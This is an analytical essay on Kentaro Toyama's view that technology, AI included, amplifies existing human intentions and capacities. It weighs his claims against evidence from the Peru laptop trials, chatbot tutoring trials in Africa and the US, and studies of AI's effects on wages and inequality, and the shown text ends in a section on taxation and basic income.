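# Kentaro Toyama's view of artificial intelligence as an amplifier of human intentions and capacities

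## The law of amplification and where it came from

Kentaro Toyama is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who writes about what digital technology can and cannot do for society. His central claim, which he calls the law of amplification, is that technology amplifies the human forces already at work where people use it, and does not replace them. These forces are the intentions, abilities and institutions of the people who design, deploy and use the technology. He came to the claim while working in India in the 2000s on projects that used computers and phones to fight poverty. He has since applied it to artificial intelligence, though he is not sure it will always hold there.

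### From computer vision to rural India

Toyama earned his doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that enables computers to interpret images and video, and continued that work at Microsoft Research. He became uneasy because he seemed to be helping "a big technology company make cool gadgets for rich people", as he told Hindi (2026) in *Are we doomed by AI?*, a profile on his university's website. In 2004 he moved to India to help Microsoft start a research lab, and over about five years he oversaw or took part in more than 50 projects in farming, health care, education and government.

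Toyama told Hindi that the vast majority of the projects succeeded as research but had no effect outside it. He described the pattern in 2025 on the podcast The Curious Advantage. Under controlled conditions, the team could get the technology to do what it wanted, the technology often helped, and the team published. When they took the same technology into ordinary settings, they ran into trouble of every kind. Benetech's 2016 review of Toyama's book *Geek Heresy* gives the explanation he settled on there. A pilot has the best partners and staff, but a wider roll-out reaches many schools where nobody can use the tool well, so even a good tool fails.

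His most detailed case is telecentres, the internet cafés that governments, charities and companies placed in poor villages to speed up development. Toyama (2011) reviewed the research on them in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* and found that most could not cover their running costs, which came to over $100 a month in a typical rural area. Many closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted non-profit or a gifted entrepreneur behind them.

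Digital Green, which Toyama oversaw at Microsoft, used locally recorded how-to videos to teach smallholders better farming. He said it was ten times as cost-effective as conventional farm advice at persuading them to adopt good practices. Even so, although camcorders were easy to buy, the number of organisations already giving farmers good advice limited the project's growth.

Toyama himself judged the 50 projects, and a high failure rate does not by itself show that people were the cause. Archon Fung made this point in *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, noting that most projects also fail in Silicon Valley, where skill and motivation are plentiful. Stronger evidence comes from the same device working in one place and failing in another, although research sites also differ from ordinary ones in how much money and attention they receive.

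Toyama left Microsoft, and in 2015 he published *Geek Heresy* and joined the Michigan faculty. The book criticizes technological solutionism, the belief that solving a social problem is mostly a matter of supplying the right technology. Bergstein, who interviewed him for MIT Technology Review that year, reported that he complained about technologists pushing "packaged interventions" at the expense of harder reforms.

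### What goes in and what comes out

The 2011 paper states the law most carefully. People bring intention and capacity to a technology. Capacity is what a person or organisation can already do through skill, money, education, connections or sound management. Technology multiplies that capacity in the direction of the intention. The result is good when these human forces are positive, and little happens when they are indifferent. When they are dysfunctional or corrupt, the technology usually fails to fix the problem and sometimes makes it worse.

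In this example, three schools have human forces of +4, 0 and −2, and each receives a tool that multiplies its force by 3. The last column shows, for contrast, a tool that adds 3 to each school's force. The numbers are illustrative and are not a formula of Toyama's.

| School | Human forces | Tool that multiplies by 3 | Tool that adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | +4 | +12 | +7 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | +3 |
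| Corrupt | −2 | −6 | +1 |

The last column shows the view Toyama opposes, that technology itself transforms institutions and every school gains from it. In his own view, the middle school stays where it was. A school can be in that row because its teachers are able but do not care, or because they are devoted but untrained. The gap between the top and bottom schools also triples, from 6 to 18, which is the basis for his further inference that spreading a technology among unequal people widens the gaps between them.

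The idea predates Toyama, and the paper credits earlier researchers. Philip Agre had argued that asking about "the Internet's impact" on politics is a mistake because the question presupposes an impact in one direction. Mark Warschauer had found that computers improved well-run schools with strong teachers but did nothing for, or even harmed, schools struggling with the basics. In 1970, Phillip Tichenor and colleagues reported that people of higher social standing absorbed more information from the mass media. Toyama's contribution was to combine these findings and apply them to international development.

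At a December 2010 debate that MIT News covered, Toyama said that computers help schools that are already good and tend to hurt schools that are functioning badly. Multiplication alone does not explain the harm, since tripling would raise a weak but willing school from +1 to +3. The harm appears once the money and teachers' time that the tool uses are subtracted. If that subtraction is 3 points, a school at +4 still rises to +9, while the school at +1 drops to 0. Toyama insists elsewhere that technology uses these resources, so the law as he uses it is better read as multiplication followed by subtraction.

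### The exchange in Boston Review

Toyama first put the argument to a general audience in "Can Technology End Poverty?", a 2010 essay that Boston Review published with a set of replies. He reprinted its core on a blog that he wrote as The Jester (2010). There he wrote that technology, "no matter how well designed", is "only a magnifier of human intent and ...".

The strongest objection came from Jenny Aker, who was working on a literacy project in Niger that used mobile phones. Aker agreed in Boston Review that technology is no cure-all, but disputed the premise that people with greater capacity get more out of it. In Niger, women had far less education than men and yet learned faster with the phones. She explained that men could leave the village more easily and so had chances to practise reading and writing that women lacked without the phones. Aker also asked what counts as a larger benefit.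 If a mobile money service brings a professional $500 a month and a farmer $10, the professional gains more in dollars, but that gain might be 25 percent of the professional's income, while the farmer's might be 80 percent of the farmer's income.

In *Kentaro Toyama Responds*, Toyama cited Aker's own peer-reviewed paper. The phones had supplemented an intensive eight-month literacy course run by a charity, Catholic Relief Services, and had magnified the charity's work. He called the difference between phones teaching people to read and phones improving a good course "subtle but earth-splitting". If phones only improve a good course, they are useless without one, and a government cannot end illiteracy just by handing them out.

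That is a fair correction to any claim that the phones did the teaching, but it does not address the comparison between women and men. Within one project, the people with less schooling gained more because the phone made up for something missing, which the law is supposed to rule out. Toyama's broader evidence was also weak. He closed by observing that American poverty had stayed at around 13 percent through four decades of invention in computing. Aker had already explained, in the case of Niger, that such figures settle little because nobody knows what the poverty rate would have been without the technology.

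His practical advice holds up better. He wrote that anyone dividing money between technology and people should invest first in whichever is more lacking, which in the poorest countries means people.

### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child did roughly the reverse. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT founded the programme, which supplied cheap, sturdy laptops to schoolchildren in poor countries. Peru took the most, about 900,000. Negroponte argued that one could give a child a laptop and walk away. GOOD's *Go Ahead, Give a Kid a Laptop and Walk Away* reports his evidence from Peru, where he said children were teaching themselves to read and write and half of those with laptops were teaching their parents.

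*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the programme in 318 rural primary schools in Peru. After 15 months, the programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used them much more at school and at home. The researchers found no evidence of an effect on test scores in mathematics or language.

Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn what to do with a laptop, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, used ten years of school records from a separate set of 531 schools. According to their 2024 working paper, 296 of these schools were randomly assigned to the programme and 235 to a control group. By the end of 2009, nearly every pupil in the programme schools had a laptop, loaded with about 200 e-books and 39 applications but without internet access.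 The control schools later received some laptops too, and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019, so the study compares schools with many laptops to schools with few.

The results changed little over the longer term. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), the team's summary of its final results, reports that second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016 rule out any gain above 0.05 standard deviations, a twentieth of the usual spread in scores. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point. The share finishing primary school on time fell by 2.1 points, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Pupils got better at using the laptops but did no better on tests of vocabulary, memory or abstract reasoning.

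A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 suggests why. Teachers in the programme were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training on the laptops, yet their digital skills were no better. They reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in control schools, who reported 3.7 hours. Pupils used the laptops more for entertainment.

This refutes Negroponte's claim but fits well with Toyama's, because the schools had little computer-based teaching for the laptops to amplify. It could also mean that the laptops were the wrong technology. The working paper cites a study by Lakdawala and colleagues of Peruvian schools that received internet access, where second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. That study was not randomised, and its schools may have differed from the laptop schools in important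 ways. Still, it leaves open the possibility that a different technology would have done more with much the same teachers.

### Whether any result could refute the law

The 2013 survey took place four years after the laptops arrived, which raises the most serious objection to the law. If an observer decides what the human forces were only after seeing how a project turned out, every outcome fits the law, because the observer can attribute any success to good intentions and capacity and any failure to their absence.

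Toyama's own examples are close to circular. In the 2011 paper he calls the presence of a capable, motivated person with a stake in a telecentre the best single predictor of its success. He then describes this person as someone who finds funds, seeks training and does whatever keeps the project going, and such a person will be found, more or less by definition, at projects that kept going. Similarly, he wrote in his Boston Review response that M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, succeeded because it amplified an existing custom of sending money home. Ignacio Mas of the Gates Foundation had warned against this kind of reasoning in his own Boston Review reply, where he argued that people say only in hindsight that a successful project met a real demand. Fung's objection goes deeper, since he doubted that the forces can be known in advance at all. Intentions often become clear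 only once people have the technology.

Pedro Ferreira, a reader of Toyama's blog, also asked whose intention the technology multiplies, since people in any school or village want different things.

The law can still be tested, but researchers have to measure intentions and capacity before the technology arrives. They have to name the people whose intentions count and measure those intentions by conduct, such as how often teachers turn up, what the budget pays for, and whether officials act on the complaints they already receive. They must measure capacity separately, for example by teachers' skills or the quality of management, and neither measure may draw on the outcome the technology is meant to improve. They then assign the technology at random among both strong and weak sites and compare the gains.

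The Peru trials compared schools with and without laptops, which did not directly test amplification. The closest evidence is in the working paper, which broke down results by the education of pupils' caregivers. The estimated harm to primary completion was relatively stronger among pupils with less educated caregivers. Toyama would expect this pattern, but the effect may not be real.

In a proper test, equal gains at strong and weak sites would be evidence against the law, and larger gains at the weak sites would be stronger evidence. Toyama has left room for such results. He called the 2011 theory a skeleton and listed among its open questions whether the notion of amplification itself needs adjusting. Aker's finding about the women in Niger already seems to count against the law. A defender could answer that the women were more eager to learn than the men, and so brought the stronger human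 forces after all, but that answer is convincing only if someone had measured their eagerness before handing out the phones.

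## What AI amplifies, and why he doubts it will solve social problems

In 2023 Toyama wrote a short statement on AI for the nonprofit news site Divided We Fall, which published it in *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, a debate by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues. He wrote that AI "is no exception" to the law of amplification and gave three pairs of examples in which the same technology does good or harm depending on who uses it. Each example is half a sentence long, so the third column below adds a step that he left implicit.

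| Technology | Human force | What AI adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | An honest writer who wants ideas | Many suggestions at once | Better brainstorming |
| ChatGPT | A student who wants marks without the work | A finished essay | Cheating |
| Deepfakes | Film-makers who want a convincing scene | Cheap, realistic fake video | Better special effects |
| Deepfakes | People who want to deceive voters | Cheap, realistic fake video | Misleading political content |
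| Face recognition | A responsible police department | Quick possible matches for a face | Police catch suspects |
| Face recognition | Sloppy officials | Quick possible matches for a face | Police arrest innocent people |

In the first two pairs, people differ in what they want. The two police departments presumably both want to arrest the right person but differ in competence, since a careful department treats a match as a lead to check. This pair fits the law least well. Sloppy officials fail to catch a false match, but the software produces it, and without it the police might never have suspected that person. More accurate software would therefore reduce wrongful arrests even if the officials stayed just as sloppy. The law leads one not to expect a technical improvement to help a badly run institution in this way.

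The examples also don't show whether AI does more good than harm overall. That depends on how many writers are honest and how many cheat, and on whether a chatbot helps both groups equally. It may well help the cheats more, since they only want a finished essay.

### Whose intentions count

On The Curious Advantage, Toyama said that both a tool's designer and its user need to be very conscious of its purpose. He then compared most technologies to double-edged swords and said that the wielder decides which way they cut.

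That is nearly right for a sword, because the smith takes no part in the fight. But a chatbot's maker trains it to favour some kinds of answer and refuse others, and that training affects every conversation, whoever is typing. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a school trial in Sierra Leone in which pupils used Google's chatbot in a mode designed for teaching. Another Gemini model counted guiding questions in about 76 percent of the chatbot's messages and outright solutions in only 2 percent, so a pupil who wanted only the answers would have got few of them.

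This does not refute the law, because Toyama can count the designer's intentions among the human forces, but it makes the law much harder to use. To predict what a chatbot will do for a lazy student, one also has to know what its maker built it to do, what the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use, here the school and the researchers) has allowed, and whose wishes prevail when the three conflict. Toyama offers no rule for this. The maker's choices also shape every user's conversations, so on this reading a chatbot used by millions amplifies its maker's intentions more than those of any single user.

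### Why good technology still needs people

The podcast's hosts help organisations adopt digital technology, and Toyama used their work as evidence against technological solutionism. If the technology is so great, he asked, why do organisations need people to help them use it? His answer is that a tool is only as useful as its users' understanding of what they are using it for. He had drawn the same lesson in India. He told Hindi that the problems his projects there tried to solve were really human ones.

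The question is less decisive than it sounds, because a technology that needs specialists to install it can still be worth having, as a hospital scanner is. AI may also need less outside help than earlier technologies, because people can instruct it in plain language. The World Bank's blog post *The binding constraint on AI in education is not technology* describes a team in a Latin American country that wanted test questions whose wrong answers reveal what a pupil has misunderstood. Most school systems lack such questions, because producing thousands of them is slow, expensive and rarely a priority. The team used Claude Code, an AI tool that requires no programming skill. Such a tool can make the work faster and cheaper, but it cannot make a ministry care about the questions, and the post itself argues that organisational culture is what limits AI in education.

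AI is a harder case for Toyama's view than laptops were, because it might supply some of the skill that untrained people lack, though it has no obvious way to cure corruption or indifference. Tutoring is a good test of that view, because a chatbot can offer teaching where good teachers are scarce.

### Chatbot tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 volunteered for after-school English lessons, and the researchers randomly assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group that had only normal classes. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in mid-2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

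Teachers had three days of training and did not teach the lessons. They supplied an opening prompt, which the programme's designers had written to make the chatbot act as a tutor, and then walked round the room keeping pupils on task.

Pupils in the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the control group, and 0.21 higher on the school's own end-of-year exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. These are large effects for six weeks, achieved despite power cuts and internet failures. Their size is uncertain for two reasons. About 36 percent of the programme group and 50 percent of the control group did not take the final test, although the effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. When they left out the largest school, the gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

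Toyama would expect pupils who were already doing well to gain most, and they did, as did pupils from better-off homes. But girls gained more than boys, although they had started behind. De Simone and colleagues advise caution about that result because it seems to be due largely to one girls' school that had been doing worse than the others. That explanation does not fit Toyama's law of amplification any better, since it means that a weak school gained more than stronger ones, but the evidence comes from only one school.

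The trial cannot show what the chatbot contributed on its own, because no group received the extra sessions with a teacher but no chatbot, and none used the chatbot without a teacher. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the added time with teachers explains the gains, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. They credit the combination of chatbot, prompts and teachers, which is close to what Toyama would say. But the results would look the same if the chatbot had done nearly all the teaching and the adults had only kept order.

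The newer trial in Sierra Leone removes one of these doubts. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in late 2025. Teachers in half the classes, chosen at random, were asked to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils in those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the plausible range runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Extra teaching time is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones, and teachers in both groups had the same training. The trial still cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the lesson plan that came with it, in which pupils worked in pairs and then discussed the topic as a class.

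It is also a fairly direct test of amplification, because an outside firm measured the pupils' mathematics before the lessons began. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation higher a pupil scored at the start, so a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for a pupil one below. *Teaching with Gemini* describes this as a common pattern in educational technology and calls the programme "not a technological fix", with teachers as essential as the chatbot. This is useful support for Toyama because Google had every reason to give its product more of the credit.

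Pupils in American trials were less keen. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, gave primary school pupils in two districts time to use an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of those who had it without a human helper never used it, and those who did tended to be the stronger pupils. Adding a helper to encourage them raised use by one to four minutes a week, far below the recommended 30, and reading scores did not improve.

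In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years as pupils practised mathematics with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach rather than give answers. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with practice on the same website without AI. Pupils seldom asked the tutor for help when they made mistakes.

Low engagement is the kind of human limit Toyama has in mind. But if his law were only about capacity, American schools should have gained more than those in Sierra Leone, because they are far richer. Toyama could reply that the pupils in Sierra Leone were more eager, and their teachers did describe them rushing to class. Without a measure of eagerness from before the trials, though, it is just as likely that a tutor helps most where good teaching is scarce. The comparison is also rough because the trials differed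 in pupils, lessons and tests.

A small British trial challenges the law further. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors, a comparison the Nigerian trial lacked. Among 165 pupils at five secondary schools, those guided by the AI solved 66 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for those who had only human tutors. If that result holds up, AI can supply a tutor's skill, a kind of competence that, according to Toyama's law, technology cannot supply. His doubts about intentions are better supported, since giving the American pupils a tutor did not make them want to use it.

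### Law, culture and social norms

Toyama concludes from his law of amplification that people should not look to technology to fix the harm technology does. He wrote for Divided We Fall that the underlying human forces are the problem and "must be changed through law, culture, and social norms". His example was the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers. He thought the writers were right to bargain over whether studios could replace them with AI, since the technology's existence was not in itself the problem. He expected studios to replace them unless a law, a contract or an outright ban prevented it.

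This goes too far as a rule against technical remedies. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues, which found that chatbots can harm learning when pupils use them as a crutch, and that a chatbot with a technical remedy, prompts designed to protect learning, did better. Toyama's point still holds in a weaker form, because somebody has to want the safer version enough to build it and choose it over the version that simply hands out answers.

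Toyama relies on rules in his own classes. ChatGPT reached his students within weeks of its release, and he has since moved most written work back to pencil and paper, done in class in the "blue books" that American colleges once used for exams. He bans laptops and phones in some courses. When students write at home, they may use AI but must say how they used it and take responsibility for what they hand in. He treats undeclared use as something like plagiarism.

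Outside the classroom, he recommends using technology deliberately. On the podcast, he contrasted opening social media to keep up with school friends, which he thinks is fine, with drifting onto it to kill time. The advice is sensible, but by his own reasoning it will most help people who already have self-control, which is one reason to want regulation as well.

Toyama thinks most digital technology is under-regulated, and he does not expect AI companies to restrain themselves individually. No company wants to "unilaterally disarm", as he put it on the podcast, though most would accept rules that bound their rivals equally. He was harsher in *AI is here* (Susarla, Fiesler and Toyama, 2024), a panel of predictions for the year. He compared AI leaders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who warn loudly about AI while building ever more powerful versions of it, to arsonists "calling in the blaze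 they stoked themselves". The two remarks are compatible, because if each company fears falling behind, its leaders can sincerely ask for rules and still keep building until the rules are in place.

Countries face the same problem, and there is no world government to bind them. Toyama said that talk of regulation in the United States always raises the fear of losing ground to China, and that governments will have to settle this through diplomacy. He also thinks regulation can protect consumers and employees while leaving room for innovation.

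By late 2026 American states had adopted some binding rules for AI developers. California already required safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York would require them of large developers from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois had added yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The White House's accord with AI companies was voluntary (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026), so it lacked the binding force that Toyama thinks rivals need.

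### Getting everything we want

In 2026 Toyama told Hindi about a different kind of harm. Leaving aside scenarios in which AI goes rogue, he said, the worst harm is that people do not realise that "getting everything we want is not a good thing". He gave the example of letting ChatGPT write the first draft of something we ought to write ourselves, and said that "we lose something in not doing it ourselves".

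Amplification partly explains this. Someone may want to become a better writer and also to finish by five o'clock, and a chatbot is far more useful for the second goal. The harm then comes from a human weakness that the technology amplifies, much as it does when people drift onto social media.

Lost skill is harder to fit into the law, in which technology multiplies whatever capacity people already have. If, using the made-up numbers from the table of schools, a writer with a capacity of 4 gets a tool that multiplies it by 3, the writer's output rises to 12. If years of reliance then reduce the writer's capacity to 1, the output falls to 3, which is less than the writer managed without the tool. The study in Türkiye suggests that this can happen to pupils. To cover such cases, Toyama would have to add that a technology can change the human forces it amplifies.

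Even that would not cover everything he told Hindi. A skilled writer might have a chatbot draft a letter of condolence, be pleased with the result and lose no skill. By the law of amplification nothing has gone wrong, because the intention was kind, the writer was able and the letter is good. Yet Toyama would probably still say that the writer had lost something. That is a moral claim about what people should do for themselves, and it needs a separate argument.

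## Why he expects AI to widen inequality and concentrate power

Toyama worries about the effects of giving everyone the same tool when some people start with far more than others. On The Curious Advantage, he said that spreading a technology widely amplifies existing inequalities, which he called a direct corollary of the law of amplification.

Toyama uses a thought experiment to argue that amplification widens inequality. He imagines giving the same internet-connected smartphone to a poor person who cannot read, a professional, and Taylor Swift or Bill Gates, and asks what each could do with it. Someone with a large following can use the phone to gain much more influence, but for someone with none, he said, the technology "only amplifies a little bit".

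Everyone in the experiment has a phone, so the difference comes from capacity. In ordinary life, differences in access and motivation add to it. Some people cannot afford a phone or data, and some who can afford both use them only to pass the time.

Whether inequality grows depends on how the technology changes each person's capacity and how we measure inequality. The table follows two people with capacities of 10 and 100. The numbers are illustrative and not Toyama's.

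| What the tool does | First person | Second person | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 to 1 |
| Doubles both | 20 | 200 | 180 | 10 to 1 |
| Multiplies by 1.5 and by 3 | 15 | 300 | 285 | 20 to 1 |
| Adds 50 to each | 60 | 150 | 90 | 2.5 to 1 |

If a tool doubles both people's capacities, the gap between them doubles, but the second person is still ten times as capable as the first. For relative inequality to grow, the tool has to multiply large capacities by more than small ones. Toyama's phrase about amplifying "a little bit" could mean a smaller multiplier or a smaller gain from the same multiplier, and relative inequality grows only in the first case. Amplification alone does not guarantee this growth, but there are good reasons to expect it in some cases, since followers attract more followers and money buys better software and people to run it.

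In Jenny Aker's example of mobile money, the gap between a professional's income and a farmer's grows while the ratio between them falls. Her figures imply that the professional started with $2,000 and the farmer with $12.50. The gap grows by $490, but the professional goes from earning 160 times as much as the farmer to about 111 times as much. The gap matters more than the ratio when people bid for the same land or the same politician's attention. Economists who study wages mostly report ratios, so they can find inequality falling where Toyama sees it rising.

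### Jobs and ownership

In *Will the AI jobs revolution bring about human revolt, too?* (October 2017), Toyama predicted that AI would put even lawyers, journalists and managers out of work. He argued that the benefits would go "to the few who own the technology" and the harm would fall on everyone else. He called this a political rather than a technological problem.

In January 2023, The Conversation asked five researchers, including Toyama, how AI would affect artists and knowledge workers. He noted that people still follow human chess a quarter of a century after a computer beat the world champion, but said most magazine readers do not care whether a person or a computer drew the picture beside an article. He therefore expected a market for niche and "handmade" work to survive, with fewer but richer creative workers, while the owners of creative technology became "the new mega-rich".

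By the 2025 podcast, he thought that within a couple of decades most people might have nothing to offer that AI could not produce cheaply, and that fewer and fewer people would have the capital to pay for computers or hire people.

Suppose a magazine publisher pays an illustrator $300 for a drawing, and a program then makes an equally good one for $3. The illustrator draws as well as before, but a publisher who does not care who made the picture will no longer pay $300 for it. AI has greatly reduced what the illustrator can charge and multiplied the publisher's capacity, since the publisher can now buy a hundred pictures for the price of one.

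This explains how Toyama can say that technology does not replace human forces and still expect it to replace workers. The human force that AI amplifies here is the publisher's wish to get pictures cheaply, and the illustrator was one way to get them. The argument also applies to power as well as money, though Toyama does not spell this out. An employer that can manage without its workers has less reason to give in when they complain or strike.

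For the same reason, he distrusts the promise that all will be well if companies use AI to augment people rather than replace them. He said on the podcast that the last 50 years give no reason to trust corporations to keep people when something cheaper is available. He cited factory robots and the shops that closed because of companies like Amazon. The two to three million truck drivers in the United States might be next, and could find "overnight" that no company would pay for their skill.

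Toyama is right that the promise depends on employers' motives, but even a sincere employer may be unable to keep it, because augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If AI lets each worker do twice as much and customers buy no more than before, the company needs half as many workers, but if lower prices bring in enough new customers, it may need more than before. Both have happened, and a list of industries that shed workers omits the ones that grew.

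### The dispute over wages

In January 2026, Lukas Althoff of Stanford and Hugo Reichardt of CREi, a research centre in Barcelona, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a new version of their economics paper, *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. They predicted that generative AI would raise average wages by 21 percent and substantially reduce wage inequality.

Their model treats each occupation as a bundle of tasks, and AI can change a task in three ways. It can automate the task by doing it alone, augment people so that they do it faster whatever their skill, or simplify the task so that it needs less skill than before. The predicted fall in inequality comes entirely from simplification.

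The model uses a scale from 1 to 7 for both skills and the demands of tasks. A worker who falls *d* points short of what a task demands in one skill produces a fraction e^(−0.044*d*²) of what the same worker would produce with no shortfall. A one-point shortfall reduces output by about 4 percent, and a three-point shortfall reduces it by about 33 percent.

If AI lowers the demand by one point, the worker who was three points short is only two points short and produces about 25 percent more. The worker who was one point short gains 4.5 percent, and a fully qualified worker gains nothing. Simplification therefore reverses the inequality corollary, because it gives the largest multiplier to the people with the least capacity. It also lets them compete for jobs that used to be out of reach, which holds down pay in those jobs.

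Toyama responded on the Detroit radio station WJR (2026), saying that the model was interesting but "ultimately just a model", and that scientists should weigh the whole body of research and not assume that any one paper is right. He also said that the paper rested on "rickety assumptions" that made its conclusion not credible. He did not identify the assumptions in the remarks that WJR published, but the paper has several that he could have meant.

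The predictions in the November 2025 draft by Althoff and Reichardt (2025) came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which estimated how far AI would lower the skill that each of 19,530 tasks requires. Their main result depended on these estimates, which they conceded they could not check directly. The June 2026 revision is better supported. It used three language models, considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and compared the ratings with job advertisements. Since 2022, employers have asked for less specialised expertise in the occupations that the models predicted AI would simplify most. That supports the prediction about skills, though making a job easier does not necessarily raise pay for its less skilled workers.

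The revision also shows that the predicted rise in wages is less robust than the predicted fall in inequality. If adopting AI costs nothing, moderate progress raises average wages by 28 percent and lowers the 90–10 ratio, which compares a wage near the top of the distribution with one near the bottom, by 24 percent. Althoff and Reichardt then added an adoption cost of about a quarter of a worker's output, and slightly more for people who learn slowly, which they estimated from who uses AI at work now. The ratio still fell by 15 percent, but average wages rose by only 0.3 percent. They consider this figure conservative because adoption costs may fall. Even so, Toyama had good reason to doubt that wages would rise much, and less reason to doubt that wage inequality would narrow.

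Two other assumptions matter more to his argument. The model has no unemployment, so a truck driver who loses a job always moves to another occupation. It therefore cannot show whether AI will leave millions without work.

Althoff and Reichardt's result also covers only wages. Suppose two employees earn 20 and 100 while the owner of their company earns 1,000, and AI changes these incomes to 30, 100 and 2,000. Wage inequality has fallen, because the better-paid employee now earns 3.3 times as much as the other, down from 5 times. But the owner now earns 20 times as much as the better-paid employee, up from 10 times. Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge that owners of capital may gain disproportionately if returns to capital rise faster than wages. Their result and Toyama's prediction about ownership could both be true.

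The paper's response to his claim about replacement is stronger. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do their work. About two-thirds of American radiology departments now use AI, yet the number of radiologists grew by 23 percent between 2016 and 2024, against 10 percent for the average occupation. Their pay grew more slowly than average. The November draft lists only four of radiologists' 29 tasks as ones AI could take over. It lists all 12 of telemarketers' tasks, and the model predicts heavy job losses for them, as Toyama would.

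Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of people's work AI will be able to do. In the moderate scenario, AI takes over 22 percent of tasks. When AI makes part of a job cheap, the part that still needs a person can become more valuable, as seems to have happened in radiology. Toyama expects AI to match most people at nearly any work they could be paid for, which would leave little of the job to become more valuable.

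Toyama is right that this is one study among dozens, but the others do not all support his view. RF Berlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a January 2026 paper by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle, who also found that poorer groups gain more from generative AI on average. In *Study: Lower-skilled workers earn more in an AI world*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute that supported his research, Althoff himself described the research as highlighting "the more optimistic case".

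Data on pay have not yet settled the matter. According to the January abstract, the predictions fit recent labour market data. In the November draft, however, only 5 to 10 percent of the predicted shift in occupations' shares of total pay had appeared by late 2025, and wages showed no meaningful effect. RF Berlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* likewise reports little evidence that adopting AI has raised workers' pay.

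### Support agents and Kenyan entrepreneurs

Field studies give firmer evidence on who becomes more productive with AI, but two of the best known have conflicting results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a generative AI assistant for technical support agents. Their study first appeared in 2023, so the assistant is several years behind current models. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in business. Novices' rate of solving problems rose by about a third, while the most skilled agents gained little or nothing.

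*Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, explains the earlier result as a spread of good practice. The assistant seems to have given weaker agents the methods that better agents already used. This is awkward for Toyama, because the tool supplied a skill that the novices lacked. The Alibaba results were less encouraging, because AI improved conversations with customers without solving more of their problems. It also disrupted the work of the best agents, which can narrow the gap between them and weaker agents by slowing them down.

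The Kenyan study fits the corollary much better. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners and gave some of them, chosen at random, an adviser running on OpenAI's GPT-4. They found no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did just over 15 percent better with the adviser, and those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. Two such businesses starting at 100 and 10 would have ended at 115 and 9.2, raising the ratio between them from 10 to 12.5.

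Otis and colleagues also examined why the results differed. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* explains that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to reject them. The study strongly supports Toyama's view because the researchers knew how well each business was doing before they handed out the technology. A better model might give less misleading advice, which could eliminate the weaker owners' losses.

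The two results may differ because the work differs. A support agent faces a fairly well-defined problem, and someone in the company has usually solved a similar one. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise profits has to judge whether a suggestion suits that shop. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds more broadly that gains are most consistent on structured tasks, while results on ambiguous tasks depend more on the user's skill and strategy.

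The corollary, then, is most plausible where people have to judge AI's output. Better AI may reduce the need for that judgement and help weaker workers catch up. But if an AI assistant makes novices as useful as veterans, employers have less reason to pay for veterans, and a slightly better assistant may make the novices unnecessary too. Workers could therefore become equally productive and still lose out to the owners.

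### Taxes, a basic income and revolt

Toyama's main remedy is steeply progressive taxation, in which richer people pay a much larger share of their income. He called it "absolutely necessary" on the podcast and sees it as a step towards universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thinks societies should seriously consider a basic income if AI and robots come to do much of what people do now.

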